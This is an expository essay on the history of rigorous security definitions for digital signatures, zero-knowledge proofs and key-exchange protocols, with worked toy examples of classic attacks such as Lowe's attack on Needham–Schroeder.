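The adversary wins if s is a valid signature on m and m is not one of the messages it submitted in step 2. Its advantage is simply

Adv(A) = Pr[A wins],

with nothing to subtract, because blind guessing almost never produces a valid signature. A scheme is secure if every polynomial-time adversary has negligible advantage. The probability covers the random choices of the key generator, the signer and the adversary. Plain RSA loses with certainty, since the adversary can skip step 2 and output 26 and 5.

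A forged signature on a random-looking number can be harmful, although Goldwasser and colleagues concede that a signature on gibberish may be only a minor nuisance. The number makes no sense as a letter, but it could be a cryptographic key, and people do sign keys. What counts as gibberish depends on the application, and a definition that excludes every forgery does not have to anticipate what users will sign.

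Both scales already appear in the conference version, so we date the first rigorous definition to 1984. One could argue for 1983, when Goldwasser, Micali and Yao published a scheme that they proved existentially unforgeable if factoring is hard. But their proof covered only generic chosen-message attacks, and nobody knew whether the scheme was secure against adaptive ones.

### Why the goal looked impossible

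In 1984 many cryptographers believed that if forging a scheme's signatures was provably as hard as factoring, the scheme could not resist chosen-message attacks. Rabin's scheme shows why. Its signature on a message is a square root of the message modulo n, and anyone who can extract such roots can factor n. Rabin could therefore prove that selective forgery was as hard as factoring for an attacker who does not choose which messages get signed.

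An attacker who can choose the messages to be signed can use the method in the proof to factor n. Suppose n = 33. The attacker secretly picks 4 and asks for a signature on its square, 16. The number 16 has four square roots modulo 33 (4, 7, 26 and 29), and the signer does not know which one the attacker picked. If the signer returns 7, the attacker adds 4 and gets 11, a factor of 33. If the signer returns 26, the sum is 30, which shares the factor 3 with 33. The other two roots don't reveal a factor, so each attempt has a one in two chance of factoring n, which is a total break.

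Rabin noticed this himself and suggested that the signer attach a random string to each message before signing. This stopped an attacker from obtaining the square root of a number it had picked. It also stopped a forger from doing so, which meant that forging no longer gave a way to factor, and the proof failed too. Diffie, in *Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, called Rabin's result "a two-edged sword".

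Hugh Williams generalized the argument in 1980. Any proof that forging is as hard as factoring gives a method for factoring the signer's modulus with the help of a forger. An attacker who can get messages signed could use that method with the real signer in place of the forger. Such a proof therefore seemed to show that the scheme was insecure against this attacker. When Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest presented their solution, they noted that Williams had been "misled by Rivest".

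### How the 1984 scheme escaped

Williams's argument assumes that the real signer can do everything the recipe requires of the forger. This assumption fails for the 1984 scheme, whose public key contains two moduli and a random number r, called the root. The recipe needs a forger that works for many different roots, including roots prepared as part of the recipe. The real signer signs only under the one root it has published, so it cannot replace the forger.

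The signer builds a tree of random numbers with the prepared root, r, at the top. They use each number to authenticate the two below it, and each number at the bottom to authenticate one message. A signature is the path from r down to the message. A tree with 20 levels of branching has room for about a million messages. To authenticate a number, the signer runs a function backwards, which requires knowing the factors of a modulus.

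Someone trying to factor the first modulus, who therefore cannot run its functions backwards, can build the tree from the bottom up by running them forwards. The resulting root looks just as random as a real signer's, and the builder can answer all the forger's requests from the finished tree. Any signature on a new message must diverge from this tree somewhere, and the divergence gives the builder, often enough to matter, what is needed to factor the modulus.

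The builder hopes to find a claw, a pair of inputs that two different functions send to the same output. Apart from a possible change of sign, one function squares its input modulo n, and the other also multiplies the square by 4. The scheme needs a modulus of a special form, which 77 has and 33 lacks. With n = 77, the first function sends 9 to 4, because 81 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 77, and the second sends 1 to 4. So 9² and (2 × 1)² leave the same remainder, and 77 divides their difference. Writing that difference as (9 + 2)(9 − 2) = 11 × 7 reveals the factors of 77.

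### Deployment and acceptance

Rivest and his co-inventors made a prototype RSA chip in 1980, but it was unreliable. The company that sold RSA was founded in 1983. *The History of Notes/Domino*, a blog, describes Lotus Notes 1.0 as the first commercially distributed product with RSA and lists digital signatures among its features. It dates the launch to December 1989 and reports that this version sold more than 35,000 copies. Silicon UK's *Tales In Tech History* gives the same launch date but does not mention signatures.

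Other evidence points to the late 1980s and after. Diffie reported in May 1988 that the fastest RSA implementations handled only a few thousand bits per second, compared with many millions for DES. Shirley Kawamoto of the research organisation MITRE wrote in a NIST workshop report that MITRE was still working toward digital signatures for its own use. The report must date from 1988 or later, because NIST had a different name before then. The early standards date from the same period: X.509 for certificates, which are signed statements of who owns a public key, in 1988; PKCS #1 in 1991; and the U.S. Digital Signature Standard in 1994.

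The first definition came in 1984, five years before deployment if deployment is dated to 1989 (a gap of −5 years), and three years before if it is dated to 1987, the date used for encryption (−3). Small private uses before 1984 are possible, but wide use almost certainly came after the definition. The signatures the public got did not necessarily meet it, however. Commercial products used RSA, whose signatures are single numbers, while the 1984 scheme's signatures contain a path through a tree. In 1988 Goldwasser and colleagues still listed as an open problem whether an adaptive attacker could universally forge RSA signatures.

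Researchers took up the definition quickly. In 1988 Bellare and Micali, in *How To Sign Given Any Trapdoor Function*, set out to meet it under weaker assumptions and mentioned only one earlier scheme that met it. In the 1992 journal version, *How to Sign Given Any Trapdoor Permutation*, they called it security in "the strongest possible natural sense". Micali was not an independent judge, since he had co-written the definition. But Cramer and Damgård (1994), in *Secure Signature Schemes based on Interactive Protocols*, used the definition in the same way, stating it in a clause without arguing for it. We therefore put its acceptance between 1988 and 1994. The first definition came 7 years after the RSA memo, and acceptance came 11 to 17 years after the memo.

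Security was easier to define for signatures than for encryption, because anyone can check a forgery by running the verification algorithm, whereas information can leak in countless ways. Semantic security needed a simpler equivalent to be convenient in proofs, but the signature definition could be used as it stood. It was also the strongest definition on both scales, so anyone who wanted a stronger one had to find a threat that neither scale covered.

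### Later additions

Cryptographers did find threats that the 1984 game does not cover. The game does not count a second signature on an already signed message as a forgery. In ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme, a signature is a pair of numbers, and anyone can change the sign of the second to get another valid signature on the same message. This caused trouble in Bitcoin, where a payment's identifier used to depend on its signature, so a stranger could change the identifier while the payment was in transit. Strong unforgeability closes this gap by letting the adversary win with any new pair of message and signature, even if the signer has already signed that message.

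The 1984 game always uses an honestly generated key, so it leaves out threats that involve keys made by an attacker. For example, the toy signature 2 on the message 8 is also valid under the key n = 55 with exponent 3, so the owner of that key could claim the signature. A property called exclusive ownership rules out such claims. A related property, message binding, means that nobody can make one signature valid for two messages, even with a specially built key. Another, non-resignability, means that nobody can take a signature on a message they don't know and produce their own signature on that message.

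In 2021 Cas Cremers and colleagues examined these properties in post-quantum signatures, which are meant to resist quantum computers. NIST gives strong unforgeability as a design goal in its 2024 standard for one such scheme, ML-DSA, and also mentions the further properties. Non-resignability proved hard to define. In 2024 Jelle Don and colleagues showed that essentially no scheme could satisfy the original definition, and cryptographers replaced it with weaker ones.

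All of these extend the 1984 definition. A strongly unforgeable scheme is also existentially unforgeable, because a signature on a new message is always a new message-signature pair. The properties that concern dishonest keys are defined by separate games, which a designer adds to the original one. These properties would be of little use in a scheme whose signatures an outsider could forge.

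## Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs reveal nothing except that a statement is true, whereas ordinary proofs tend to reveal more. For example, the obvious way to prove that a road map allows a round trip through every town exactly once is to draw the trip, which also gives the listener the route. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) asked how much of this extra information a proof has to reveal. Their conference paper contains both the definition of a zero-knowledge proof and the first example, so there was no gap between the first scheme and the first definition.

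### The three properties

In their model, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier that runs in polynomial time, and both may toss coins. They compared an ordinary proof to one written in a book, and theirs to one explained in class, where the listeners can ask questions. Let x be the statement, |x| its length and ε a negligible function. A protocol counts as a proof if it has two properties:

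- Completeness: if x is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε(|x|).
- Soundness: if x is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε(|x|), whatever the prover does.

These protect the verifier. The third property, zero knowledge, protects the prover against any verifier V*, including one that departs from the protocol to extract information. V*'s view consists of the statement, its own coin tosses and the messages. The protocol is zero-knowledge if for every polynomial-time V* there is an efficient simulator M, which never talks to the prover, such that every polynomial-time distinguisher D satisfies

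|Pr[D outputs 1 on V*'s view] − Pr[D outputs 1 on M(x)]| ≤ ε(|x|)

for every true x. If the simulator's output has exactly the same distribution as the view, the protocol is perfectly zero-knowledge.

In 1985, zero knowledge was the lowest point on a scale of how much knowledge a prover conveys. A prover conveys at most f bits if there is a simulator whose output can be distinguished from the real conversation with advantage at most 1 − 2^−f, which is 0 when f = 0. The 1985 paper's example is a reporter who telephones a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could have typed out the same conversations at home, with the same probabilities, he learned nothing from the call.

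The coin tosses belong in the view because a conversation can look harmless without them. In the attack on Rabin's signatures, for example, anyone could fake the exchanged numbers, 16 and 7, by starting from 7 and squaring it. But the attacker also remembers picking 4, and that reveals a factor of 33. The journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) illustrates the point with a protocol that has the same weakness.

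The definition covers dishonest verifiers for a similar reason. Suppose the prover wants to show that a number y has no square root modulo n. The verifier tosses a coin, sends either a random square or y times a random square, and asks which it was. The prover can always tell if y has no root, but can only guess if y has one, because the two kinds of number then look identical. An honest verifier learns nothing because it already knows every answer, but a dishonest one can send 42 to find out whether 42 has a square root modulo n. Nobody knows how to compute that efficiently without the factors of n. The numbers in this protocol are also ciphertexts of Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme, so a prover that answered every query would be decrypting messages for the verifier. The protocol in the 1985 paper prevents this by making the verifier first show that it knows how it produced each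 number.

### A proof about two graphs

The standard teaching example came a year later, in Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (conference paper 1986, journal version 1991). A graph is a set of numbered points, some joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one produces the other. Nobody knew a fast general way to find the renumbering for large graphs.

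Take G₀ to be the path 1–2–3–4 and G₁ the path 2–4–1–3. The prover knows the renumbering φ that turns G₀ into G₁, which sends 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 3. (Anyone can find it for graphs this small.) One round goes as follows:

1. The prover picks a random renumbering π, applies it to G₁ and sends the result, H. If π sends 1 to 4, 2 to 3, 3 to 2 and 4 to 1, then H is the path 3–1–4–2.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks to see how H comes from G₀ or how it comes from G₁.
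3. For G₁, the prover sends π. For G₀, the prover sends the combination of φ followed by π, which takes 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 4 and 4 to 2.
4. The verifier applies the renumbering it received to the graph it asked about, and checks that the result is H.

If the two graphs are not isomorphic, H cannot be a renumbering of both, so a cheating prover passes the round with probability at most ½. It can reach ½ by guessing which graph the verifier will ask about and renumbering that graph to make H. After k independent rounds, its chance of passing them all is at most 2^−k, or about one in a million for k = 20.

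The simulator uses the cheating prover's method. It guesses which graph the verifier will ask about, renumbers that graph at random to get H, and runs the verifier on H. If the guess was right, it records the round; otherwise it discards the attempt, resets the verifier to its earlier state and tries again. When the graphs are isomorphic, a random renumbering of G₀ looks exactly like a random renumbering of G₁, so H reveals nothing about the guess, and even a dishonest verifier asks about the guessed graph with probability ½. Each round therefore takes an average of 1·½ + 2·¼ + 3·⅛ + … = 2 tries. Discarding the failed attempts does not change the distribution of the successful ones, so the proof is perfectly zero-knowledge.

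The simulator's ability to reset the verifier does not undermine soundness, because a real prover cannot reset a real verifier. However, a transcript of the proof would not convince a third party, who could not tell it from one the simulator produced.

Goldreich and colleagues later showed that, if secure encryption exists, every statement with a short, easily checked proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, including the road-map statement.

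### Was there an earlier practice?

Zero-knowledge proofs had no gap between practice and definition because the definition came first. Before the 1985 paper, nobody had set out to build a proof that reveals nothing but its conclusion, since nobody had said what that would mean. Primitives of this type can be called definition-first. Their gap is zero by construction, so it is poor evidence that cryptographers can define an existing practice quickly.

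Passwords and other older ways of proving identity are weak candidates for an early, unnamed form of zero-knowledge proof. The user reveals a password to whoever checks it, and in systems with a shared key the checker already holds the secret.

Blum's 1982 protocol for tossing a coin by telephone is a better candidate. It requires a number n of a special form whose factors only one party knows, and Blum found a way for that party to show that n has this form without handing over the factors. Goldwasser and colleagues re-examined it in 1989 and proved a slightly modified version perfectly zero-knowledge, but it was unclear how much the original revealed about the factors. They also re-examined two protocols from an unpublished 1984 manuscript by Goldwasser and Micali. The original claim was only that these protocols did not help a verifier factor n, which resembles calling encryption secure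 because nobody can find the key. Both also turned out to satisfy the stronger definition of zero-knowledge.

If Blum's protocol counts as the first scheme, the gap is three years. But Blum designed it to protect one particular secret rather than as a general tool, so zero is the better figure. The 1985 date is reliable, although the first page of the journal version dates the conference version to 1986 and gives page numbers that belong to the paper by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson.

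### Proofs in sequence

The definition caught on at once. At the 1986 International Congress of Mathematicians, Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, simply referred his audience to it for the formal details. But a protocol could satisfy the definition when run once and still leak a secret when run twice.

Goldreich and Krawczyk proved this in 1990, in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, with a protocol built for the purpose. For each length n there is a set S of strings of 4n bits. Random members of S look like random strings, and no efficient algorithm can find a member of S. The verifier sends a random string. If it belongs to S, the prover replies with K(x), the answer to a yes-or-no question about the input x that no efficient algorithm can settle. Otherwise the prover replies with a random member of S.

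In a single run, the verifier almost certainly receives a member of S, which a simulator can imitate with a random string. In a second run, a dishonest verifier sends that member back and receives K(x). The verifier could exploit the first reply only by returning it to a prover of unlimited power, since the reply doesn't help with any efficient computation.

The repair gives the verifier an auxiliary input, a string h that stands for whatever it learned beforehand. The simulator gets the same string, and its output must be indistinguishable from the verifier's view for every true x and every h. Under this definition, the two-run protocol is not zero-knowledge even when run once, because if h is a member of S, the verifier obtains K(x), which the simulator cannot compute even with the same h.

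Several researchers saw the need for this independently. Yair Oren published on it in 1987, as did Martin Tompa and Heather Woll. Goldwasser and colleagues adopted it in the journal version of their paper, where they wrote that "only time will tell if these definitions are the right ones". In *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (1994), Goldreich and Oren showed that a protocol made up entirely of parts that satisfy the repaired definition satisfies it too. They also argued that every known zero-knowledge proof already satisfied it, because the simulators in those proofs, like the one for graphs, treat the verifier as a black box and work whatever information it has.

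The seriousness of the flaw depends on the prover. The counterexample needs a prover that can do what no efficient algorithm can, and real provers are ordinary computers. Birrell and Vadhan's *Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers* (2009) showed that when the prover is efficient, a proof that meets the 1985 definition still meets it when repeated on the same statement, provided the number of runs does not grow with the length of the input. Protocol designers need a stronger guarantee, but this one makes the original definition look less broken than the 1990 result alone suggests.

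### Proving that one knows something

Soundness guarantees that a statement is true, which is not enough for identification. Every valid public key has a matching secret key, so the verifier learns nothing from a proof that one exists. The person at the other end has to show that they know the secret key.

The 1985 paper informally describes what it means for a machine to know something. A machine knows the factors of a number if an efficient algorithm could use the machine to compute them, perhaps by running it several times with altered inputs. In the graph protocol, a prover that can answer questions about both G₀ and G₁ knows φ in this sense, because an algorithm called an extractor can compute φ from its answers. The extractor lets the prover send H, asks about G₁, resets the prover to the moment after it sent H, and asks about G₀. In the example, the extractor learns that π sends 2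 to 3 and that φ followed by π sends 1 to 3, so φ must send 1 to 2. The other three values follow in the same way.

An exact definition took longer. Other researchers published formal versions, but in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) called the commonly cited ones unsatisfactory and inadequate for some of the applications that relied on them. In their definition, each protocol has a knowledge error κ, which is roughly the chance of passing without the knowledge. One round of the graph protocol has a knowledge error of ½. If a prover convinces the verifier with probability p greater than κ, the extractor must recover the secret in an expected time of at most a polynomial in the input length, divided by p − κ. Extraction may therefore take a long time when p is barely above κ. In *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, Goldreich later judged this definition adequate but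 disliked its dependence on expected running time, and proposed a stricter variant.

### Proofs at the same time

Auxiliary input does not help when proofs overlap. Goldreich and Krawczyk also constructed two protocols that each satisfy the repaired definition but leak when run in parallel. The protocols use many indexed sets whose members are hard to find. In the first protocol, the prover names a random index and reveals K(x) if the verifier presents a member of the corresponding set. In the second, the verifier names an index and the prover sends a member of the corresponding set. A verifier running both can copy the index from the first protocol into the second, receive a member, and present it in the first to obtain K(x).

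This mattered because designers wanted to save time by running all the rounds of a proof at once. In the graph protocol, the simulator would then have to guess all the questions together. For 40 rounds it would need about a trillion tries on average, compared with 80 when the rounds run one after another. Goldreich and Krawczyk showed that a cleverer black-box simulator would not help. If a three-message proof with a negligible chance of cheating has a black-box simulator, the verifier could have checked the statement efficiently without a prover. Five-message zero-knowledge proofs of graph isomorphism do exist.

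On a network the overlaps are less orderly, because an attacker can open many sessions and delay its replies in each. Resetting one session may then undo the simulator's progress in others, and the repeated work can grow exponentially. In 1998 Dwork, Naor and Amit Sahai defined concurrent zero knowledge, which requires a simulator that works for any such interleaving. Concurrent zero knowledge added a guarantee for settings that need it, but did not replace the auxiliary-input definition.

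### Deployment long after definition

Acceptance of the auxiliary-input definition can reasonably be dated to somewhere between 1990 and 2001. By 1990, Goldreich and Krawczyk were using it as an established notion, and in 2001 Goldreich's textbook *Foundations of Cryptography* presented it as the version to use in applications. Goldreich contributed to both works, so the range depends heavily on one person's judgement.

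Substantial public use came even later. It can conveniently be dated to October 2016, when the cryptocurrency Zcash launched with proofs that a payment is valid even though its amount and parties are hidden. Smaller uses probably came first, especially in identification, for which Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Shamir published a scheme in 1987. An earlier date would make the gap smaller but still negative, because that scheme drew on the 1985 paper.

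Zcash's proofs also differ from those of 1985. Each is a single short message, a form that Blum, Paul Feldman and Micali defined in 1988. They are sound only against provers with limited computing power, a weaker kind of soundness that Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau introduced in the 1980s. Cryptographers now call such protocols arguments, but their inventors first called them interactive proofs, which according to Goldreich and colleagues caused "an enormous amount of confusion". These changes came decades before Zcash, so the gap from deployment to definition is still negative whichever definition is used.

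| Starting event | Closing event | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| First scheme, 1985 | First definition, 1985 | 0 |
| Blum's coin-tossing protocol, 1982 | First definition, 1985 | 3 |
| First scheme, 1985 | Auxiliary input, 1987 | 2 |
| First scheme, 1985 | Its acceptance, 1990–2001 | 5–16 |
| First scheme, 1985 | Proofs of knowledge, 1992 | 7 |
| First scheme, 1985 | Concurrent zero knowledge, 1998 | 13 |
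| Zcash, 2016 | First definition, 1985 | −31 |
| Zcash, 2016 | Acceptance of auxiliary input, 1990–2001 | −26 to −15 |

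## Key exchange

Symmetric encryption requires both sides to hold the same key, but two computers that have never communicated don't share one. A key-exchange protocol lets them agree on a key over a network where strangers can read and alter messages. They use this key, called the session key, for one conversation and then discard it.

Diffie and Hellman published the first such protocol in 1976, in the paper that proposed public-key encryption. Alice and Bob publicly agree on a prime and a base, for example 11 and 2. Alice picks the secret number 3 and sends 2³ = 8. Bob picks 4 and sends 5, the remainder when 2⁴ = 16 is divided by 11. Alice cubes Bob's 5 to get 125, and Bob raises Alice's 8 to the fourth power to get 4,096. Divided by 11, both leave a remainder of 4, which is the shared key. If the prime is suitable and has several hundred digits, nobody knows an efficient way for an eavesdropper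 to compute the key from the two numbers sent.

However, neither side knows who sent the number it received. An intruder who can replace messages might pick the secret 2 and send 2² = 4 to both. Alice then computes 9 as her key and Bob computes 3, and the intruder can compute both keys from the numbers it intercepted. This lets the intruder read each message and re-encrypt it for the recipient.

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published protocols that let two computers confirm each other's identity with the help of a trusted server. MIT built Kerberos, which uses the same arrangement, for its campus network in the 1980s and released it to the public in 1989. Netscape added SSL to its web browser around 1995. *Provably secure session key distribution* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1995) described Kerberos as popular and noted that the problem it addressed had lacked a definition.

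### Why the goal was hard to define

By 1985 encryption, pseudorandom generation and signatures all had rigorous definitions, and many researchers thought that the basic primitives were finished. Bellare and Rogaway (1993) argued in *Entity Authentication and Key Distribution* that the field had missed one. Hundreds of papers had proposed protocols for authentication and key distribution, and an "alarming fraction" of the protocols were flawed. Rogaway heard about the problem from security architects at IBM, who were interested in Kerberos but could not explain to him what it was for. He decided to assume that there was a real problem behind their interest.

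The older definitions did not carry over easily. In the encryption games, the adversary attacks one key that an honest referee has set up. In key exchange, the adversary controls the network, so every message Alice receives comes from the adversary. It can also run many sessions at once and use a reply from one to answer a question in another. Some session keys will leak, and a leak in one session should not harm the others.

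It's not even obvious what it means for Alice to have spoken to Bob. An adversary can always make both sides accept by passing their messages along unchanged. Bellare and Rogaway argued in 1993 that this does no harm, because the adversary has only acted as a wire. Their definition of authentication therefore requires that, except with negligible probability, a party accepts only if its intended partner has had a matching conversation, in which each received what the other sent, in order. The last message is an exception, since its sender cannot know whether it arrived.

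### The model

In the model, each party can run any number of copies of the protocol, called instances, and each instance communicates only with the adversary. Rogaway's later account gives the adversary four kinds of request, or query:

- Send delivers a message of the adversary's choice to an instance and returns the reply. The adversary also sees whether the instance has accepted, meaning that it now holds a session key.
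- Reveal returns the session key of an instance that has accepted.
- Corrupt returns a party's long-term secrets and the internal state of its instances.
- Test is the challenge. In Game 1 it returns the real session key of the chosen instance, and in Game 0 it returns a random key.

The advantage is again the probability that the adversary outputs 1 in Game 1 minus the probability that it does so in Game 0.

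Without a further rule, every protocol would fail. The adversary could reveal an instance's key, test the same instance and compare the results. It could also relay messages between Alice and Bob without changing them, reveal the key of Bob's instance and test Alice's instance, which holds the same key. The tested instance must therefore be fresh. Alice's instance stops being fresh if the adversary reveals its key, reveals the key of its partner (Bob's instance at the other end), or corrupts Alice or Bob. Rogaway sees this as a common pattern in definitions, which allow for what nobody can prevent and require that the adversary gain nothing significant beyond it.

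The toy Diffie–Hellman exchange fails even with the freshness rule. The adversary starts an instance of Alice that expects to talk to Bob, answers it with 4 and computes her key, 9. Alice's instance is still fresh, because the adversary has revealed no keys and corrupted no one. The adversary then tests that instance and outputs 1 if it gets 9. If random keys are spread evenly over the numbers from 1 to 10, its advantage is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and with a large prime it is almost 1.

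The original 1993 version was narrower, with no Corrupt query, and covered only parties who already shared a long-term key. Such parties still need session keys, partly so that an attacker cannot replay messages from an old session in a new one. The 1995 paper gave a separate definition for Kerberos, where each user shares a key with a server but not with other users. Other researchers extended the approach to public keys.

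### Lowe's attack

One of the protocols Needham and Schroeder published in 1978 uses public-key encryption. Seventeen years later, Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how to defeat it. Once Alice and Bob have each other's public keys, they exchange three messages. Alice sends her name and a fresh random number, N_A, encrypted with Bob's public key. Bob sends back N_A and a random number of his own, N_B, encrypted with Alice's public key. Alice then sends back N_B, encrypted with Bob's public key. Each seems to have proved their identity by decrypting a message that only they could read.

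The intruder in Lowe's attack is a legitimate user of the network, with a public key of its own, and the attack begins when Alice chooses to contact it:

1. Alice sends the intruder her name and N_A, encrypted for the intruder.
2. The intruder decrypts this, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it to him as if it came from Alice.
3. Bob replies with N_A and N_B, encrypted for Alice. The intruder intercepts the reply but cannot read it.
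4. The intruder forwards the reply to Alice unchanged, as its own answer to her first message.
5. Alice decrypts it, finds the N_A she was expecting, and returns N_B encrypted for the intruder.
6. The intruder decrypts N_B, encrypts it for Bob and sends it to him.

Bob now believes he has set up a session with Alice, who has never contacted him. The intruder also knows both random numbers, which Needham and Schroeder had suggested using to authenticate later messages. Lowe pointed out that if Bob is a bank, the intruder can include the numbers in a request to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to its own.

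The repair is to add Bob's name to the second message. Alice expects a reply from the intruder, so she will then reject one that names Bob. Bellare and Rogaway's 1993 authentication protocol already included both parties' names in its second message, though it used shared keys.

A definition would have exposed the problem, because Bob accepts although no instance of Alice has had a matching conversation with him. The designers would also have had to decide whether an attacker may be a legitimate user. The 1993 model did not allow this, but a model with a Corrupt query does, since the adversary can take over a user's identity. However, Lowe found the attack with a program that searches a simplified model of the protocol, as described in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), and not by trying to prove the protocol secure in Bellare and Rogaway's model.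 The program found no attack on the repaired version in a small system, and Lowe proved that this result extends to systems of any size. His analysis treated encryption as unbreakable. *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2008) presents a proof for the repaired protocol that covers real encryption schemes.

### Repairing the definition

Soon after the 1995 paper appeared, Rackoff found that a protocol could satisfy its definition and still be unsafe for some applications. Rogaway traces the fault to a rule that the Test query must be the adversary's last query. He discusses this in connection with the 1995 paper, but the rule was already in the 1993 paper.

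The rule against further queries after Test matters because real attackers can keep interfering once a key is in use. Suppose Alice is already using her session key while Bob waits for a final message, and a badly designed protocol has Bob tell anyone who sends him a key whether it is correct. The adversary in the game cannot exploit this, because it cannot guess a long key before the Test query and may not ask Bob anything afterwards. But suppose Alice combines the key with an order to buy or sell, so that anyone who knows the order can work out the key. A real attacker can calculate which key would fit "buy" and learn the order by asking Bob whether that key is correct. Dropping the rule fixes the definition, because the adversary can then send Bob the key it got from Test and learn whether it is real.

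Identifying an instance's partner took longer to settle. The 1993 paper used matching conversations, but Rogaway came to think that these focused on something irrelevant. The 1995 paper required only that some function exist that could identify partners from the message record. Rogaway regretted this "almost immediately", because it was hard to explain and use. In a 2000 paper with David Pointcheval, he and Bellare switched to session identifiers, which are labels that the two partners share with no other instance.

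Choo, Boyd and Hitchcock compared these versions in *Examining Indistinguishability-Based Proof Models for Key Establishment Protocols* (2005). They reported that the partner function for the 1995 paper's own protocol had turned out to be flawed. They also showed that the basic 2000 model, which in effect ruled out Corrupt queries, allowed a proof of security for an insecure protocol. Later authors who claimed to work in the 1993 model had been adding a Corrupt query that the original lacked, so they were not using its exact definition.

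### Rival models

In 2001 Canetti and Krawczyk, in *Analysis of Key-Exchange Protocols and Their Use for Building Secure Channels*, found that the 1993 definition did not guarantee that a key was safe to use for its main purpose, encrypting and authenticating messages. Their own definition guarantees this if the encryption and authentication are also secure and the designer combines them properly. It requires that two honest parties who complete matching sessions get the same key, and that no efficient adversary can distinguish a fresh key from a random one with probability more than negligibly above ½. It doesn't require sessions to finish, so a protocol that always hangs satisfies it.

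Canetti and Krawczyk also strengthened the adversary. A Session-state Reveal query returns the temporary data of an unfinished session, such as the secret exponent in a Diffie–Hellman exchange, but the adversary may not use it on the tested session or its partner. Each protocol's designer specifies what this data includes. Sessions can also expire, which erases their keys, and the adversary may corrupt a party to the tested session once that party's copy has expired. The tested session's key must remain secret even then. This property is called forward secrecy, and it protects old conversations if a long-term key is stolen later.

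LaMacchia, Lauter and Mityagin (2006) observed that the existing definitions still did not cover several families of attacks. Their extended model, published in 2007 in *Stronger Security of Authenticated Key Exchange*, lets the adversary learn secrets from the tested session. If the adversary has interfered with that session, it may learn either the long-term secret of the party running it or the random secret that party chose for the session, but not both. They designed a protocol, NAXOS, and proved it secure in this model.

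Other researchers claimed that the new model's query for session secrets was at least as strong as Session-state Reveal. *Session-state Reveal is stronger than Ephemeral Key Reveal* (Cremers, 2008) refuted this by showing that NAXOS is insecure if the adversary may use Session-state Reveal. NAXOS illustrates how the two queries differ. Alice hashes her session secret with her long-term secret to get an exponent x, then sends X = g^x, where g is the public base. Her session key is a hash of the two names and three numbers, one of which is X^b, where b is Bob's long-term secret.

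An intruder can pass X on to Bob but replace his reply to Alice with g^z, where the intruder has chosen z. Knowing z, it can compute the other two numbers. Bob computes X^b during his own session, which is not the partner of Alice's because the two have seen different messages. If Session-state Reveal returns X^b from Bob's session, the intruder has Alice's key and her session is still fresh. The extended model's query returns only Bob's session secret, which does not give the intruder X^b, so that model does not count this attack. But it does count attacks that use the tested session's own random secret, which Canetti and Krawczyk's model excludes.

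Cremers compared the CK and eCK models, and a variant that Krawczyk had used for a protocol called HMQV, in *Examining indistinguishability-based security models for key exchange protocols* (2011). An earlier report, *Formally and Practically Relating the CK, CK-HMQV, and eCK Security Models* (2009), shows that the three are formally incomparable, so a proof in one does not generally imply security in another. For each model, it also gives attacks that the others do not cover. A proof within a single model could be unreliable too. In *Another look at HMQV*, Alfred Menezes presented attacks that recovered a victim's long-term key despite HMQV's security proof, and identified fallacies in the proof.

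### Choices still open in 2024

*Falsifiability, Composability, and Comparability of Game-based Security Models for Key Exchange Protocols* (Brzuska, Cremers and colleagues, 2024) reports that key exchange still has no standard security notion. It examines four choices that anyone designing a security model has to make.

The first question is whether to define security by a game or by a simulator, although they think the line between the two has blurred. They also return to the question of which sessions count as partners. Matching conversations are so strict a test that adding one irrelevant bit to a secure protocol can make it count as insecure. But if a definition only requires that some suitable session identifier exist, a critic has to break the protocol under every possible choice of identifier to show that it is insecure. Brzuska and colleagues propose treating two sessions as partners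 if they have the same key. They prove that an attack under this rule is also an attack under any other rule that meets certain basic conditions. TLS 1.3 includes a hash of the whole conversation in the key, so this rule identifies the same partners as matching conversations as long as nobody can find two inputs that produce the same key.

The number of Test queries affects how much a proof guarantees. If the adversary can make only one, a proof that all the session keys are safe to use has to replace them with random keys one at a time, which multiplies the bound on the adversary's advantage by the number of sessions, n. If the protocol's own proof already loses a factor of n, the total loss is n². For a billion sessions, n² is about 2^60, so a bound of 2^−100 becomes 2^−40. Allowing many Test queries, all answered with real keys or all with random ones, avoids the factor of n that comes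 from replacing the keys one at a time.

The last choice is how to treat adversaries that break the freshness rule. A model can exclude them from the start, leave their forbidden queries unanswered, or count them as having lost afterwards. The extended model needs the third option because the adversary may test a session before it is known whether that session will be fresh.

Brzuska and colleagues offer their own model, so they have a reason to stress the disorder. But they do not claim that everyone should adopt a single model. Different applications need protection against different leaks, and protection reduces efficiency, so there may be no best model for all of them.

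### A 17-year gap or a censored case

The argument for a 17-year gap is that Bellare and Rogaway published a rigorous definition in 1993 and its central idea has survived. Later game-based models keep the hostile network, the many sessions and the test of whether a fresh key looks random. Canetti and Krawczyk's definition closely follows this approach, although they changed what the adversary can do. Encryption also gained stronger definitions after 1982, but people still regard it as having been defined by then.

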